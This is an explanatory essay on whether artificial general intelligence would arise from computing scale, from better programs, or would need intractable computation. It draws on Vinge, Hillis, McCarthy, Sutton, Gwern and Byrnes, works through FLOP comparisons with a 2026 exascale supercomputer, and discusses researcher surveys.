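# Does machine intelligence emerge from sheer computing power, or does it need longer runs than anyone can carry out?

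## What the disagreement is about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do the range of intellectual work that people do, at about their level or above. Researchers have tried to build one since the mid-twentieth century and still disagree about what is missing. Some think it needs better hardware, some think it needs better programs, and others suspect that the right program would take longer to run than anyone could wait.

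In August 1992, Thinking Machines Corporation, an American supercomputer maker, held a workshop on this question called "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks". The company had an interest in the answer. According to MIT Technology Review's *Thinking Machines* (2006), Danny Hillis co-founded it in 1982, while he was a student at MIT, to build the world's first artificial intelligence, and its motto was "building a machine that will be proud of us".

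Our knowledge of the discussion comes from *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. The participants broadly agreed that minds can exist without biological tissue and that algorithms are central to having a mind. They disagreed about how much raw computing power a brain has. A minority thought that the largest computers of 1992 were within a factor of 1,000 of the brain's power. The majority accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that a single neuron computes far more than most people believed, in which case the hardware might fall short by a factor of as much as ten billion.

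Vinge credits all this to a personal communication from Kurt Thearling and doesn't say how many people were in each camp. He thought that if the gap was ten orders of magnitude, superhuman machines might never come. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips.

The workshop participants disagreed only about hardware. Nearly all of them thought algorithms were essential, so a participant could believe that machines were almost fast enough and still expect a long wait for the program. The wider debate has three main positions. The first is that computing power alone will produce intelligence once machines are fast and large enough. The second is that only the program is missing, and ordinary computers could run it if anyone knew how to write it. The third is that such a program may well exist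 but needs more computation than any practical run can supply.

### The computing terms

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Calculating the price of 1.3 kilograms of apples at 2.50 a kilogram takes one FLOP, and adding the result to the shopping bill takes another. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine does each second. A shopper who does one calculation a second on a pocket calculator works at 1 FLOP/s.

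The TOP500 list has publicly ranked supercomputers in these units since June 1993. Its first leader was a CM-5 built by Thinking Machines, which reached 59.7 billion FLOP/s on Linpack, a test that involves solving a large set of linear equations, according to TOP500's *No 1. system in June 1993*. The leader in June 2026 was LineShine, in Shenzhen, at 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s, according to TOP500 (2026). It kept first place that November, as Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports. LineShine is an exascale machine, meaning it performs at least 10^18 FLOP/s. The shopper with the calculator would need about 70 billion years to match one second of its work.

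The CM-5 can stand in for the largest computers of 1992, although its score dates from ten months later. On that basis, the workshop's guess of "within three orders of magnitude" puts the brain at no more than about 6 × 10^13 FLOP/s, and its guess of "ten orders short" puts the brain at about 6 × 10^20. LineShine, now the fastest machine, is about 37 million times faster than the CM-5, or 7.6 orders of magnitude. That makes it at least 37,000 times faster than the brain if the first guess was right, but about 270 times slower if the second was. Moravec's forty years, counted from the workshop, end in 2032.

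The comparison is rough because estimates of the brain's power vary widely and because the ranking no longer gives a good picture of how much computing power exists. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* quotes an estimate from the list's compilers that five American cloud companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, much of it in enormous clusters built for AI.

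FLOP and FLOP/s are easy to mix up. They differ as a distance differs from a speed, and the same division connects them:

time in seconds = FLOP the job needs ÷ FLOP/s the machine delivers

For example, a job of 10^24 FLOP would take the CM-5 about 530,000 years and LineShine a little over five days if each machine kept up its Linpack speed, which many jobs do not allow. LineShine reaches only 0.022 × 10^18 FLOP/s, about a hundredth of its Linpack score, on the High-Performance Conjugate Gradient benchmark, another standard test in which moving data takes longer than the arithmetic. At that rate, the job would take seventeen months. So a claim that some computation is "feasible on an exascale machine" can be off by a factor of a hundred, regardless of how much computation intelligence requires.

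A training run is the computation that sets a model's internal numbers from data or practice, and inference is running the trained model to get answers or actions from it. An email spam filter involves both. In the training run, its makers feed it many messages that people have marked as junk or not junk, and the program adjusts its numbers until its guesses mostly agree with the marks. Sorting a new message when it arrives is inference. Training and inference each require their own computation, so an argument that intelligence "takes too much computation" could be about either. A system might need an impossibly long training run but little computation for inference, or the reverse.

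A batch job is a program that somebody submits to a shared supercomputer, which runs it for a limited time when machines are free. If the program doesn't finish in that time, the user has to submit it again and wait for another turn. So the longest computation a scientist can carry out depends on the time limit as well as on the speed of the machine.

In a serial computation, the steps must happen one after another, while in a parallel computation, many processors can carry out steps at the same time. Peeling a sack of potatoes is parallel work, so ten people can do it in roughly a tenth of the time one person takes. Baking a loaf of bread is serial, because the dough has to rise before it goes into the oven, and extra bakers can't make it rise any faster.

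Thinking Machines had bet on work that could be split among many processors. Its first computer, the Connection Machine, had 65,536 very simple processors working at once. Tamiko Thiel, an artist who helped to design it, explains that serial supercomputers of the time executed one instruction after another and had reached a limit set by the speed of light, because a signal can't cross a wire any faster. Parallel machines get around that limit only when the work can be divided. John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, thought that parallelism had no advantage in itself (*What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, 2007). Many processors together are much faster than one can be, but they are awkward to program, and people put up with that when they need the speed. He believed that the computers of the 1970s would already have been fast enough for anyone who knew how to program them.

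### Two meanings of "emergent"

People on different sides of this debate often say that intelligence will "emerge", but they do not always mean the same thing. The philosopher G. H. Lewes coined the term in 1875. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergence* starts from a general sense in which a property is emergent if it arises once a system reaches a certain level of complexity and is distinct from the properties of the system's parts. The pressure of a gas is a simple example, because no single molecule has a pressure.

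Applied to computers, "emerge" can mean that a machine becomes intelligent without a program aimed at making it so, because people have connected enough hardware for some other purpose. Vinge's suggestion that large computer networks might "wake up" is an example.

Emergence can also mean that a learning program acquires abilities that nobody programmed into it. The usual example is language models, which developers train to predict the next word of a text but which can also do other things. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, list studies that use "emergent" in this way for numerical understanding, analogical reasoning and legal reasoning, none of which the developers had explicitly trained for.

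These claims differ in how much people have to supply. People write a language model's learning procedure, gather its training text and pay for its training run, but they don't write the abilities that result. A model that picks up arithmetic is evidence of what a learning program can do with enough data and computation. It is very little evidence about whether hardware would become intelligent without such a program. A person can consistently expect learning programs to gain new abilities and dismiss the idea that hardware alone would become intelligent.

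In Thiel's account, Hillis reasoned that intelligence arises from 86 billion simple, richly connected neurons, so artificial intelligence ought to be able to arise from a huge number of simple, richly connected processors. Which side of the disagreement this supports depends on what the processors would be running, which the argument leaves open.

Krakauer and colleagues make a related distinction, based on where a system's structure comes from. In what they call "knowledge-out" emergence, simple parts following simple rules produce something complex. Their example is quartz, which generates a voltage under pressure (piezoelectricity) because of how silicon and oxygen atoms bond in bulk, without having been designed or selected to do so. In "knowledge-in" emergence, the system takes up structure from a rich environment, as brains and economies do. They put language models firmly in this second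 group, and add that "emerged" is often used here in place of plainer words such as "trained", "evolved" or "engineered". The two categories match the two meanings above only loosely, because a computer network that woke up would be made of parts far more elaborate than atoms and would already store a great deal of human knowledge.

Researchers also disagree about whether emergence has to be sudden. Research on language models usually follows a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, which defines an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. They added that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. But an ability that nobody programmed can still improve gradually, and Krakauer and colleagues point out that emergence in the older scientific sense does not require an abrupt change. They look for a new and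 simpler description that predicts how the system behaves, just as pressure and temperature let an engineer predict how a gas behaves without tracking its molecules. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) found no consensus on a definition. They judged that the competing definitions differ mainly over whether to look for emergence in a model's test scores or in its inner workings.

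### Three senses of "possible"

"Possible" can mean different things. A computation may be possible in the sense that some program would eventually finish it, given unlimited time and memory. It may be possible within the resources of the universe. Or it may be possible with the machines, budgets and years that people have.

Some problems fail even the most generous of these tests. As McCarthy recounts, Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that in certain parts of mathematics, no algorithm can be guaranteed to solve every problem. One example is deciding whether an arbitrary sentence of first-order logic, a standard formal language for mathematics, is a theorem. The physicist Roger Penrose has used such results to argue that computers cannot do what human minds do. McCarthy answered that people cannot guarantee to solve every such problem either. The participants at the 1992 workshop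 had little sympathy for arguments against machine intelligence, and all three views in this debate assume that a computer could in principle be intelligent.

The gap between the other two senses is easier to see with an example. Suppose a host has to decide whom to invite to a party, subject to conditions such as "invite Ann, or invite Ben, or leave out Carla". Each guest is a yes-or-no choice, so every extra guest doubles the number of possible lists. With *n* guests there are 2^*n* of them. A program that simply tries every list will always finish, and if checking a list took a single operation (it would take more), LineShine would need the following times:

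| Guests | Possible lists | Time on LineShine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10^18 | half a second |
| 80 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 6 days |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 18,000 years |
| 400 | 2.6 × 10^120 | 4 × 10^94 years |

Anyone who can get LineShine for a week can do the computation for eighty guests. A hundred guests are out of reach for one machine, though the computation is physically possible. If each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe were a LineShine that had been running since the Big Bang, together they would have done about 10^116 operations, still more than 20,000 times too few for four hundred guests.

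Computer scientists call a problem intractable when it is solvable in principle but the computation it needs grows too fast with its size to carry out in practice. The party problem belongs to a family called NP-complete, for which every known general method seems to need time that grows exponentially, though nobody has proved that no fast method exists. The table also shows only the crudest way of searching, and McCarthy notes that people often solve problems of this family far faster than the general algorithms guarantee, though not every time.

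Faster hardware makes more jobs practical, but how much it helps depends on the job. The 37-million-fold speed-up from the CM-5 to LineShine, over thirty-three years, cut a fixed job of 10^24 FLOP from half a million years to five days. The same speed-up lets the party host's search through every list handle only about 25 more guests in the same time. Much of the argument over whether AGI is practical is about which of these two jobs it resembles.

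## The view that intelligence appears once machines are powerful enough

This view has two versions. In the older one, a large enough computer or network will become intelligent even though nobody has written or trained a program to make it so. In the modern one, which has much better evidence, a fairly simple learning program will become intelligent if people give it enough computation and data.

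### Machines that wake up

In 1993, Vinge listed several possible routes to superhuman intelligence, one of which was that large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single entity. He thought the arrival of superhuman intelligence would probably surprise people, perhaps even the researchers who set it off. He imagined one of them protesting that their previous models were all "catatonic" and that they had only been tweaking some parameters. If everyday objects contained networked computers by then, it might seem as if all our artifacts had woken at once. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

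Science fiction had already made the idea familiar. In Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), the authorities of a lunar colony keep attaching hardware to their main computer until it becomes conscious. In Arthur C. Clarke's short story "Dial F for Frankenstein", also from the 1960s, satellites link the world's telephone systems and the network comes alive.

Vinge thought a single intelligent computer would need powerful hardware, but that hardware alone would not be enough. He expected its software to take a lot of experimenting, with many false starts, so he thought self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. He wrote almost nothing about how a network would wake up.

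### Hillis on what a builder would need

In his essay *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden* (1988), Danny Hillis was more cautious about sheer numbers of processors than he sounds in Thiel's account of why he built the Connection Machine. The essay begins with snowflakes, whose intricate patterns follow from simple rules about how neighbouring water molecules interact. The same rules produce whirlpools and boiling. If intelligence emerged in this way from randomly connected neurons, a builder could keep wiring artificial neurons together until the network reached a critical mass and began to think. Hillis called the idea seductive because it would let people build intelligence without first understanding it, and he thought understanding it was probably a long way off.

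Hillis objected that the concept of emergence offers no guidance on how to build such a system and no insight into why it would work. Suppose somebody connects a million artificial neurons and nothing happens. They could add another million, connect the neurons differently, or change what each neuron does, and the idea of a critical mass gives them no reason to choose one over another. Hillis also suspected that some people liked emergence because they feared mechanical explanations of the mind, and emergence gave them "a reassuring fog in which to hide the soul".

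He didn't think a builder had to understand everything, though. Physicists can reproduce whirlpools and turbulence on a computer with very simplified particles, which have the same mass and speed, move along a hexagonal grid and bounce off one another like billiard balls. Real molecules behave differently, but the simulation works because it conserves energy and the number of particles. The physicists who built it knew a lot about fluids, which helped them pick out the features that mattered.

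Hillis had also evolved programs that sort numbers. Each simulated individual carried a pattern of comparisons and exchanges, and its chance of surviving depended on how accurately and efficiently that pattern sorted. Survivors had offspring that combined their patterns, with occasional random mutations. After tens of thousands of generations, a population of hundreds of thousands had evolved very efficient sorting programs. Hillis did not understand in detail how they worked, and he admitted that if the experiment had failed, he would have had very little idea how to fix it. But he had supplied a measure of success and a procedure for improving the programs, both of which Clarke's telephone network lacks.

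Hillis based his proposal on a parable about apes that imitate one another's sounds. The most repeated sounds, or "songs", spread and combine. Some become associated with particular moods or activities, so an ape who listens can tell when another has found food or is about to attack. Apes that remember songs well then do better, their brains grow, and the songs develop into knowledge and ways of thinking. Hillis offered this as a story, not a theory. In its terms, the engineer's job is to build the ape, an artificial substrate with whatever emergent properties thought requires. People would then teach it human knowledge, much as they teach a child. He guessed that the substrate would not be intelligent until they did.

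The builder would need to know how much information the substrate must store, how fast it must access that information, which senses and movements thought depends on, and at least some of the principles by which the substrate works. Hillis admitted that the plan was "just a dream".

### Does the word explain anything?

In 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, objected more broadly in *The Futility of Emergence* to treating "emergence" as an explanation in its own right. He argued that the usual definition, taken literally, covers everything larger than a quark, so it can't explain why we see one thing and not another. Someone who learns that intelligence is emergent can make no new predictions about minds. He accepted saying that one thing "emerges from" another if a specific model follows, as when a physicist explains how chemistry arises from interactions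 between atoms. Yudkowsky suggested deleting the word "emergent" from a sentence and checking whether the meaning changes.

*Reply to The Futility of Emergence*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, makes that comparison for consciousness and finds a difference. Calling consciousness an emergent phenomenon means that it arises from interactions among smaller things that aren't conscious, while merely calling it a phenomenon doesn't mean that. This seems right, since the claim would be false if one special part of the brain were conscious by itself. Similarly, calling a bee colony's behaviour emergent means denying that the queen directs it.

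However, a word can be meaningful without explaining much. In his review *Emergence* (2026), which covers fields from physics to sociology, the physicist Ross McKenzie recommends several methods for studying emergent properties, including "toy models". These leave out nearly all detail, so they may reveal the least that a system needs to have the property. His main example is the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down and influence their neighbours. Physicists can use it to calculate the temperature below which the whole grid becomes magnetic. Nobody has done anything comparable for the waking network. No one has said which interactions between telephone exchanges would amount to thinking, or how many exchanges it would take. Yudkowsky's complaint is therefore valid against the older idea, even if he was too hard on the word.

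### What the hardware did

The older idea has had a long trial because the stall in hardware progress that Vinge had thought possible never came. Supercomputers have become tens of millions of times faster since 1993, and computer networks now reach most of the world's population. Yet nobody has reported a supercomputer or a network that began doing general intellectual work without a program that people had written or trained.

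A believer could reply that the threshold is still ahead. On the most pessimistic guess at the 1992 workshop, even LineShine is slower than a brain. On the most optimistic guess it is far faster, but a believer can always raise the threshold, because nobody specified where it was. There is also reason not to expect intelligence from size alone. Doubling the number of processors in a supercomputer lets the same program run faster or handle a bigger problem. Experience changes the connections in a brain, but the data that pass through a computer don't change how it treats later data unless the program provides for that.

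The trial is less conclusive for a network that includes its users. Such a network contains billions of intelligent people from the start, and Vinge didn't explain how anyone would distinguish its waking up from ordinary human cooperation.

The trial also doesn't count against artificial neurons that learn. In *AI and why I built the Connection Machine*, a Web of Stories interview recorded in October 2016, Hillis recalled that he had built the machine partly to increase the number of artificial neurons. He thought he had increased it by a factor of perhaps 10,000 and was still short by another factor of a thousand to a million. He said that once machines were big enough and people had enough training data, networks worked well with "pretty much" the algorithms that researchers had imagined in the 1950s and 1960s. This is one man's recollection, and he was talking mainly about recognition,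 such as identifying a face. But if he is right, scale was what this kind of intelligence had lacked, and it helped only in combination with a training algorithm and data.

### The bitter lesson

The computer scientist Rich Sutton generalized from cases like this one in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that seventy years of AI research show that general methods that make use of computation win in the end, by a large margin. He traced this to the falling cost of computation. During a typical research project, the available computing power hardly changes, so the quickest way to get better results is to build in what people know about the problem. Over a somewhat longer period, far more computing power becomes available, and the built-in knowledge gets in the way of methods that could use it.

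He gave four examples. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, but the methods that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search through possible moves. About twenty years later, search also succeeded in Go, along with programs that learned by playing against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers replaced hand-designed searches for edges and shapes with neural networks, which are programs loosely modelled on connected neurons and trained by changing the strengths of the connections.

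Sutton concluded that researchers should stop building the contents of minds into machines and build in only the methods for discovering such contents. He thought two methods, search and learning, could use any amount of computation.

This is a claim about what kind of program to write. Somebody still has to find a method that turns computation into ability, and extra computation does not help every method equally. The search through party lists gained very little from more computation. Sutton says that even the vision networks keep a few built-in assumptions about images. Chess, Go, speech and vision are each one kind of task, so expecting the pattern to continue all the way to AGI is extrapolation.

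### From predicting text to general skills

The extrapolation looked less wild after May 2020, when OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), 117 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next piece of text, yet it could translate, do some arithmetic and unscramble anagrams after seeing a few examples in its input. In his 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the independent writer Gwern took this as support for what he called the strong scaling hypothesis. This holds that once researchers have a network design that they can enlarge and apply to almost anything, they can simply train ever larger versions, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data.

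He contrasted this with a weak scaling hypothesis, which he attributed to the company DeepMind. On that view, researchers must invent the right algorithms piece by piece, with the pieces roughly comparable to the parts of a mammal's brain, and can then enlarge each one.

The argument for the strong version depends on how developers score a text predictor. Before each character, the model gives every possible character a probability. If it gave probability *p* to the one that actually comes next, its error is −log₂ *p* bits. A model that was certain and right scores 0, and one that was split evenly between two characters scores 1. Training adjusts the parameters to make the average error smaller. Gwern's account of what happens along the way, with rough figures, goes like this:

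| Average error, bits per character | What the model has picked up |
| --- | --- |
| 8 | Nothing yet: it guesses at random |
| about 5 | How common each letter is, and how often spaces come |
| 3 to 4 | Spelling, punctuation and plurals |
| just under 3 | Which words keep company, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington" |
| about 2 | Enough word order for some sentences to make sense |
| 1 to 2 | A few human-sounding sentences, though a character may be alive and then, ten sentences later, dead |
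| about 0.7 | What people achieve at the same task |

The early gains in predicting text are large and need no understanding, while later gains are tiny and need a lot of it. One of Gwern's examples is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model with no information about names can only give "he" and "she" equal odds, which adds one bit to its prediction error. Spread over the sentence's 73 characters, this is about 0.014 bits per character. Any reader would notice the mistake, but it barely affects the score. To remove thousands of errors this small, a model has to keep track of who is alive, what happens to ice cream in a freezer and what the people at a dinner party want from one another, because the people who wrote the text knew these things and their words depend on them.

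Gwern argued that a model can rely on memorising its training text only while there is little to memorise. A network can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would take up, so at first it stores them. Text from the whole internet contains far more sums than that, and eventually learning to add takes less space than storing the answers. He thought the switch might be abrupt, which researchers still dispute.

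He explained GPT-3's ability to pick up tasks from examples in the same way. Internet text contains so many slightly different tasks that a model cannot learn each one separately, so it predicts better by learning a general procedure for working out the task from the text so far.

Experiments outside language fit this account. Gwern cites Procgen and CoinRun, video games that generate new levels for training AI agents. Agents trained on hundreds of levels learned those levels one by one and got worse at others, while agents trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen.

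Like the older idea, the modern one holds that nobody designs the abilities. OpenAI's engineers did not write a translation routine for GPT-3, just as Hillis did not write the sorting programs that he evolved. Vinge's researchers, surprised after tweaking some parameters, sound more like people training a model than like bystanders at a telephone exchange. The modern idea drops the notion that hardware alone can produce these abilities, without a learning program and an enormous amount of human writing to learn from. This is close to Hillis's plan to teach human knowledge to an artificial substrate, but he expected the substrate to work before the lessons began, whereas a language model's network becomes useful by learning from human text.

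Hardware still matters a great deal. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. At its Linpack speed, the CM-5 would have needed about 167,000 years to do that much arithmetic, while LineShine would need about 40 hours.

### Doubts about scaling

Gwern himself had not found the argument from prediction convincing before GPT-3. He granted that a model with a low enough error would have to be intelligent, but this didn't show that a real training run could reach that error. Computer scientists know of several algorithms that would solve any problem in theory but would need computers bigger than the universe. Text prediction might have been similarly impractical. It might have needed more text than exists, networks larger by a hundred orders of magnitude, or a different design altogether. A model might also have gone on absorbing surface facts forever without learning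 to reason.

GPT-3 persuaded Gwern because its error kept falling with size at the rate researchers expected from smaller models. In the formula he used, error is proportional to *C*^−0.048, where *C* is the computation spent on training. Ten times the computation cuts the error by only about a tenth, and a thousand times cuts it by about 28%. The formula doesn't show which abilities each reduction will bring. Gwern wrote that he didn't know what a larger model would learn. As far as he knew, nobody else did either, and nobody had predicted quantitatively that GPT-3's abilities would appear at the size they did.

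Another objection is that text leaves too much out. *Future of AI Research* (2025), a report by the presidential panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), discusses this in its chapter on robots and other AI systems with bodies. The chapter argues that an agent that only reads text or watches video can't learn how to make decisions and act in the world, because writers leave everyday common sense unstated. Gwern would answer that unstated knowledge still affects which words people write, so a good enough predictor will recover it. The disagreement is about how much of a trace common sense leaves in writing, and whether anyone has enough writing and computation to recover it. The chapter doesn't rule out Gwern's view, since it accepts that having a body is not strictly necessary for learning how causes work.

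### How many researchers expect scaling to be enough

The AAAI panel also surveyed 475 people from the society's community. About 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and roughly a fifth were students. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling would produce AGI.

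The 76% may not be a share of all 475 respondents. They chose which topics to answer questions about, and a little over 55% answered those on reasoning, while 31% answered those on AI with bodies. AAAI warns that the people who answered the questions on AI with bodies were self-selected. The survey also went out before the report appeared in March 2025, so the answers don't cover systems released since.

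The survey question was about "scaling up current AI approaches", which covers more than language models. Respondents who answered "no" were rejecting the strong scaling hypothesis as applied to the methods of early 2025. They could still accept the bitter lesson, expecting methods that rely on computation to work best in the long run but thinking that researchers have yet to find the right one for learning. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a narrower claim when he told the news agency AFP that "just scaling up" language models would not lead to human-level AI.

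The same AFP story, carried by Digital Journal, contrasts the survey with predictions from the heads of two companies that build the largest models. Sam Altman of OpenAI had written that systems pointing towards AGI were "coming into view", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said that AGI might come as early as 2026. AFP observed that such predictions help to justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing hardware and energy. That is a reason to be cautious about the forecasts, though company leaders also see their own systems before outsiders do.

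Many of the academics thought a different kind of program was needed. Of those who answered the AAAI questions on reasoning, 61.8% estimated that symbolic techniques, in which a program applies explicit rules to explicit statements, would have to make up at least half of any system that reasons as well as a person.

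## The view that the right program would run on modest hardware

John McCarthy thought both that AI needed a different kind of program and that modest hardware could run it. In 2007, he wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough to be intelligent, "if only we knew how to program them".

McCarthy offered this view as his own opinion, without a calculation. It follows from his explanation of how people and programs differ. He thought computers already had plenty of speed and memory but lacked most of the mechanisms people think with, because programmers could put in only the mechanisms they understood. So when a computer needed an enormous amount of computation to match a person, McCarthy concluded that its designers did not know how to do the task efficiently.

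McCarthy applied this view to chess. Human players divide a position into parts, analyse each part, then work out how the parts affect one another. Chess programs lacked this mechanism, so they considered the position as a whole and made up for it with extra computation. Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov, used many millions of times as much computation as a human player. Sutton later cited its victory as evidence for relying on computation. McCarthy thought it showed a gap in understanding, and he expected that closing the gap would give human-level chess programs that computed far less.

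McCarthy was partly right that modest hardware would be enough for the right program. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Steven Byrnes quotes a remark by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that playing chess much better than people takes a brain much smaller than an insect's. After a rough check, Byrnes thought a network like that of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, could do it with fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honey bee has perhaps a billion synapses (connections between neurons). But McCarthy had imagined that people would first understand the mechanisms and then write them down. AlphaZero instead learned them by playing against itself, which took far more computation than playing a single game does.

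### Hillis's estimate of what a person knows

In his 1988 essay, Hillis tried to work out how big a thinking machine would have to be by estimating how many bits (binary digits) it takes to store everything a typical person has learned. The number of synapses, which he cited an estimate of roughly 10^15 for, gives an upper limit, but much of that capacity might be idle. Testing people on words picked at random from a dictionary gives a lower limit, because people also know things that aren't in the dictionary.

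His main estimate came from how fast people memorise. In experiments with random syllables, people manage at most about one "chunk" a second, and Hillis thought it safe to assume that a chunk holds less than 100 bits. He then imagined a twenty-year-old who had learned at this speed for sixteen hours a day and never forgotten anything:

20 years × 365 days × 16 hours × 3,600 seconds × 100 bits ≈ 4.2 × 10^10 bits

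Hillis rounded this to "less than 50 billion bits". He thought the real figure was much lower, since he knew of no evidence that people commit more than a few bits a second to long-term memory. At that rate, he estimated a total of 10^9 bits, plus or minus two orders of magnitude, or about 1.25 megabytes to 12.5 gigabytes. As a builder of machines, he found the number encouraging, but he disliked the idea that his lifetime of memories could fit on a reel of magnetic tape.

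Hillis himself pointed out several weaknesses in his estimate. The syllable experiments tested only one sensory channel, and the optic nerve carries more than a million times as much information. The estimate would be far too low if the brain stored images directly, but he doubted that it does. In tests of exceptional visual memory, people get about five minutes to memorise a pattern of 100 by 100 dots, and they can probably pass by remembering a few hundred bits, or about one bit a second.

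The estimate also assumes the most compact encoding, which would probably be awkward to compute with. And it leaves out whatever people inherit, which Hillis described as the framework that makes learned knowledge usable. This omission matters a lot for McCarthy's claim, because the inherited part may include the mechanisms that nobody knows how to program.

The hardware would also have to read its memory quickly. Hillis guessed that a mind consults large fractions of its knowledge several times a second. Assuming an encoding only 10% efficient, he calculated that a machine would have to read about 10^11 bits a second. Conventional computers of 1988 read between 10^6 and 10^8. His own Connection Machine read about 10^11, a match that he admitted was "not entirely coincidence".

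If Hillis was right, an ordinary computer of 1988 could probably hold what a person knows but was at least a thousand times too slow at reading it. That contradicts McCarthy's opinion of the computers of the 1970s. But Hillis called his access rate a guess, and he conceded that most measurements at the time suggested that people search their memories one item at a time, which would require less speed.

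### Byrnes's gaming PC

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, made a similar estimate for modern hardware and also estimated the arithmetic required. He considered only the hardware needed to run a finished AGI, not to create one. The AGI had to be able to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, and Byrnes allowed about three years for people to make the program efficient once the method for building it was widely known.

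He gave a 75% chance that a single gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090, a high-end graphics card in January 2023, could run such a program at human speed. He gave an 85% chance that a high-end gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or faster.

He treated the brain's computation as an upper limit. Adapting a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, he assumed 10^14 synapses, each passing on 0.1 to 1 signals a second, and counted one FLOP per signal. This gives 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, and the RTX 4090 can do 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

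Byrnes thought the real requirement was well below this. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them, which is orders of magnitude slower. He thought imitating each neuron would be wasteful in the same way. Programmers who understood the brain's learning methods could write them directly for silicon, and he guessed that this would reduce the computation needed by a factor of about 100, though he acknowledged giving no justification for that number.

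He based his memory estimate on GPT-3. He guessed that it would fit into 100 gigabytes after compression, and that it held about 100 times as much as any one person knows about grammar, vocabulary, celebrity gossip and so on. That works out to one gigabyte per person. He thought at least a tenth of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, stores this kind of knowledge, so the whole cortex would hold about 10 gigabytes. Storing 100 bits a second, day and night, for 25 years would give the same total.

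In June 2024, Byrnes called this a mistake after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books nearly word for word. He raised his limit to 100 gigabytes but didn't change his odds, because he thought his other guesses left enough room for error.

| | Hillis, 1988 | Byrnes, 2023–24 | One RTX 4090 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stored knowledge | 0.125 gigabytes, within a factor of 100 | at most 10 gigabytes, later 100 | 24 gigabytes |
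| Reading speed | 12.5 gigabytes a second | 1,000 gigabytes a second is plenty | 1,000 gigabytes a second |
| Arithmetic | no estimate | at most 10^14 FLOP/s | 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s |

The correction matters more than Byrnes allowed. If a person's knowledge takes up 100 gigabytes, it doesn't fit in the card's memory, so the program would need several cards or have to fetch data from somewhere slower.

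One commenter's more basic objection was that a graphics card reaches its rated speed only when it multiplies dense tables of numbers, while each neuron in a brain connects to only a small fraction of the others. The commenter thought that running a brain-sized network on such hardware would take about 10^17 FLOP/s. The speed of reading from memory could also be the limit. A network of 10^14 synapses would need about 10^14 bytes a second, and one card supplies 10^12, so the network would need about 100 cards. The brain might hold very little knowledge and still need an enormous circuit, because circuits that compute quickly and efficiently tend to be large.

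Byrnes answered that if the brain's size let it think with less computation, it should need less arithmetic than GPT-3 for a comparable piece of thinking. By his numbers, it needs about ten times more. The commenter recalculated and found the two roughly equal, which still isn't the large saving that would support the objection. But both comparisons assume that a step of GPT-3 and a third of a second of human thought do similar amounts of work, which nobody can measure. Another reader complained that Byrnes had assumed his conclusion by supposing that a 2022 language model already held everything a person needs for language. For this reason, I expect the memory estimate to be the weakest part of his argument.

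If the first commenter is right and Byrnes's estimate is a thousand times too low, the program would need 10^17 FLOP/s. LineShine's Linpack speed is 22 times that, so the program would still run on existing machines, though no longer on a home computer.

### A brain in a box in a basement

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), subtitled "Brain in a box in a basement", Byrnes extended his claim from running an AGI to training one. He argued that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack, and that their developers make up for its absence with huge amounts of computation and engineering.

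Byrnes offered the human cortex as proof that a single design can learn many fields. In his view, the cortex is more or less one learning algorithm, repeated across about 100 million similar units, that starts out knowing almost nothing. The brain's design has to fit in a fairly small genome, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people with this design invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which their ancestors on the savannah had needed. Byrnes concluded that a single AGI design could likewise teach itself industrial design or robotics without engineers adapting it to each field.

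The brain shows that general intelligence can fit into something the size of a brain, but it is weaker evidence that the algorithm is simple. In a comment on the essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the brain seemed far more complex to him than a language model. He added that one could explain the core of a modern language model in a thirty-page guide, even though it had taken many years of research to develop.

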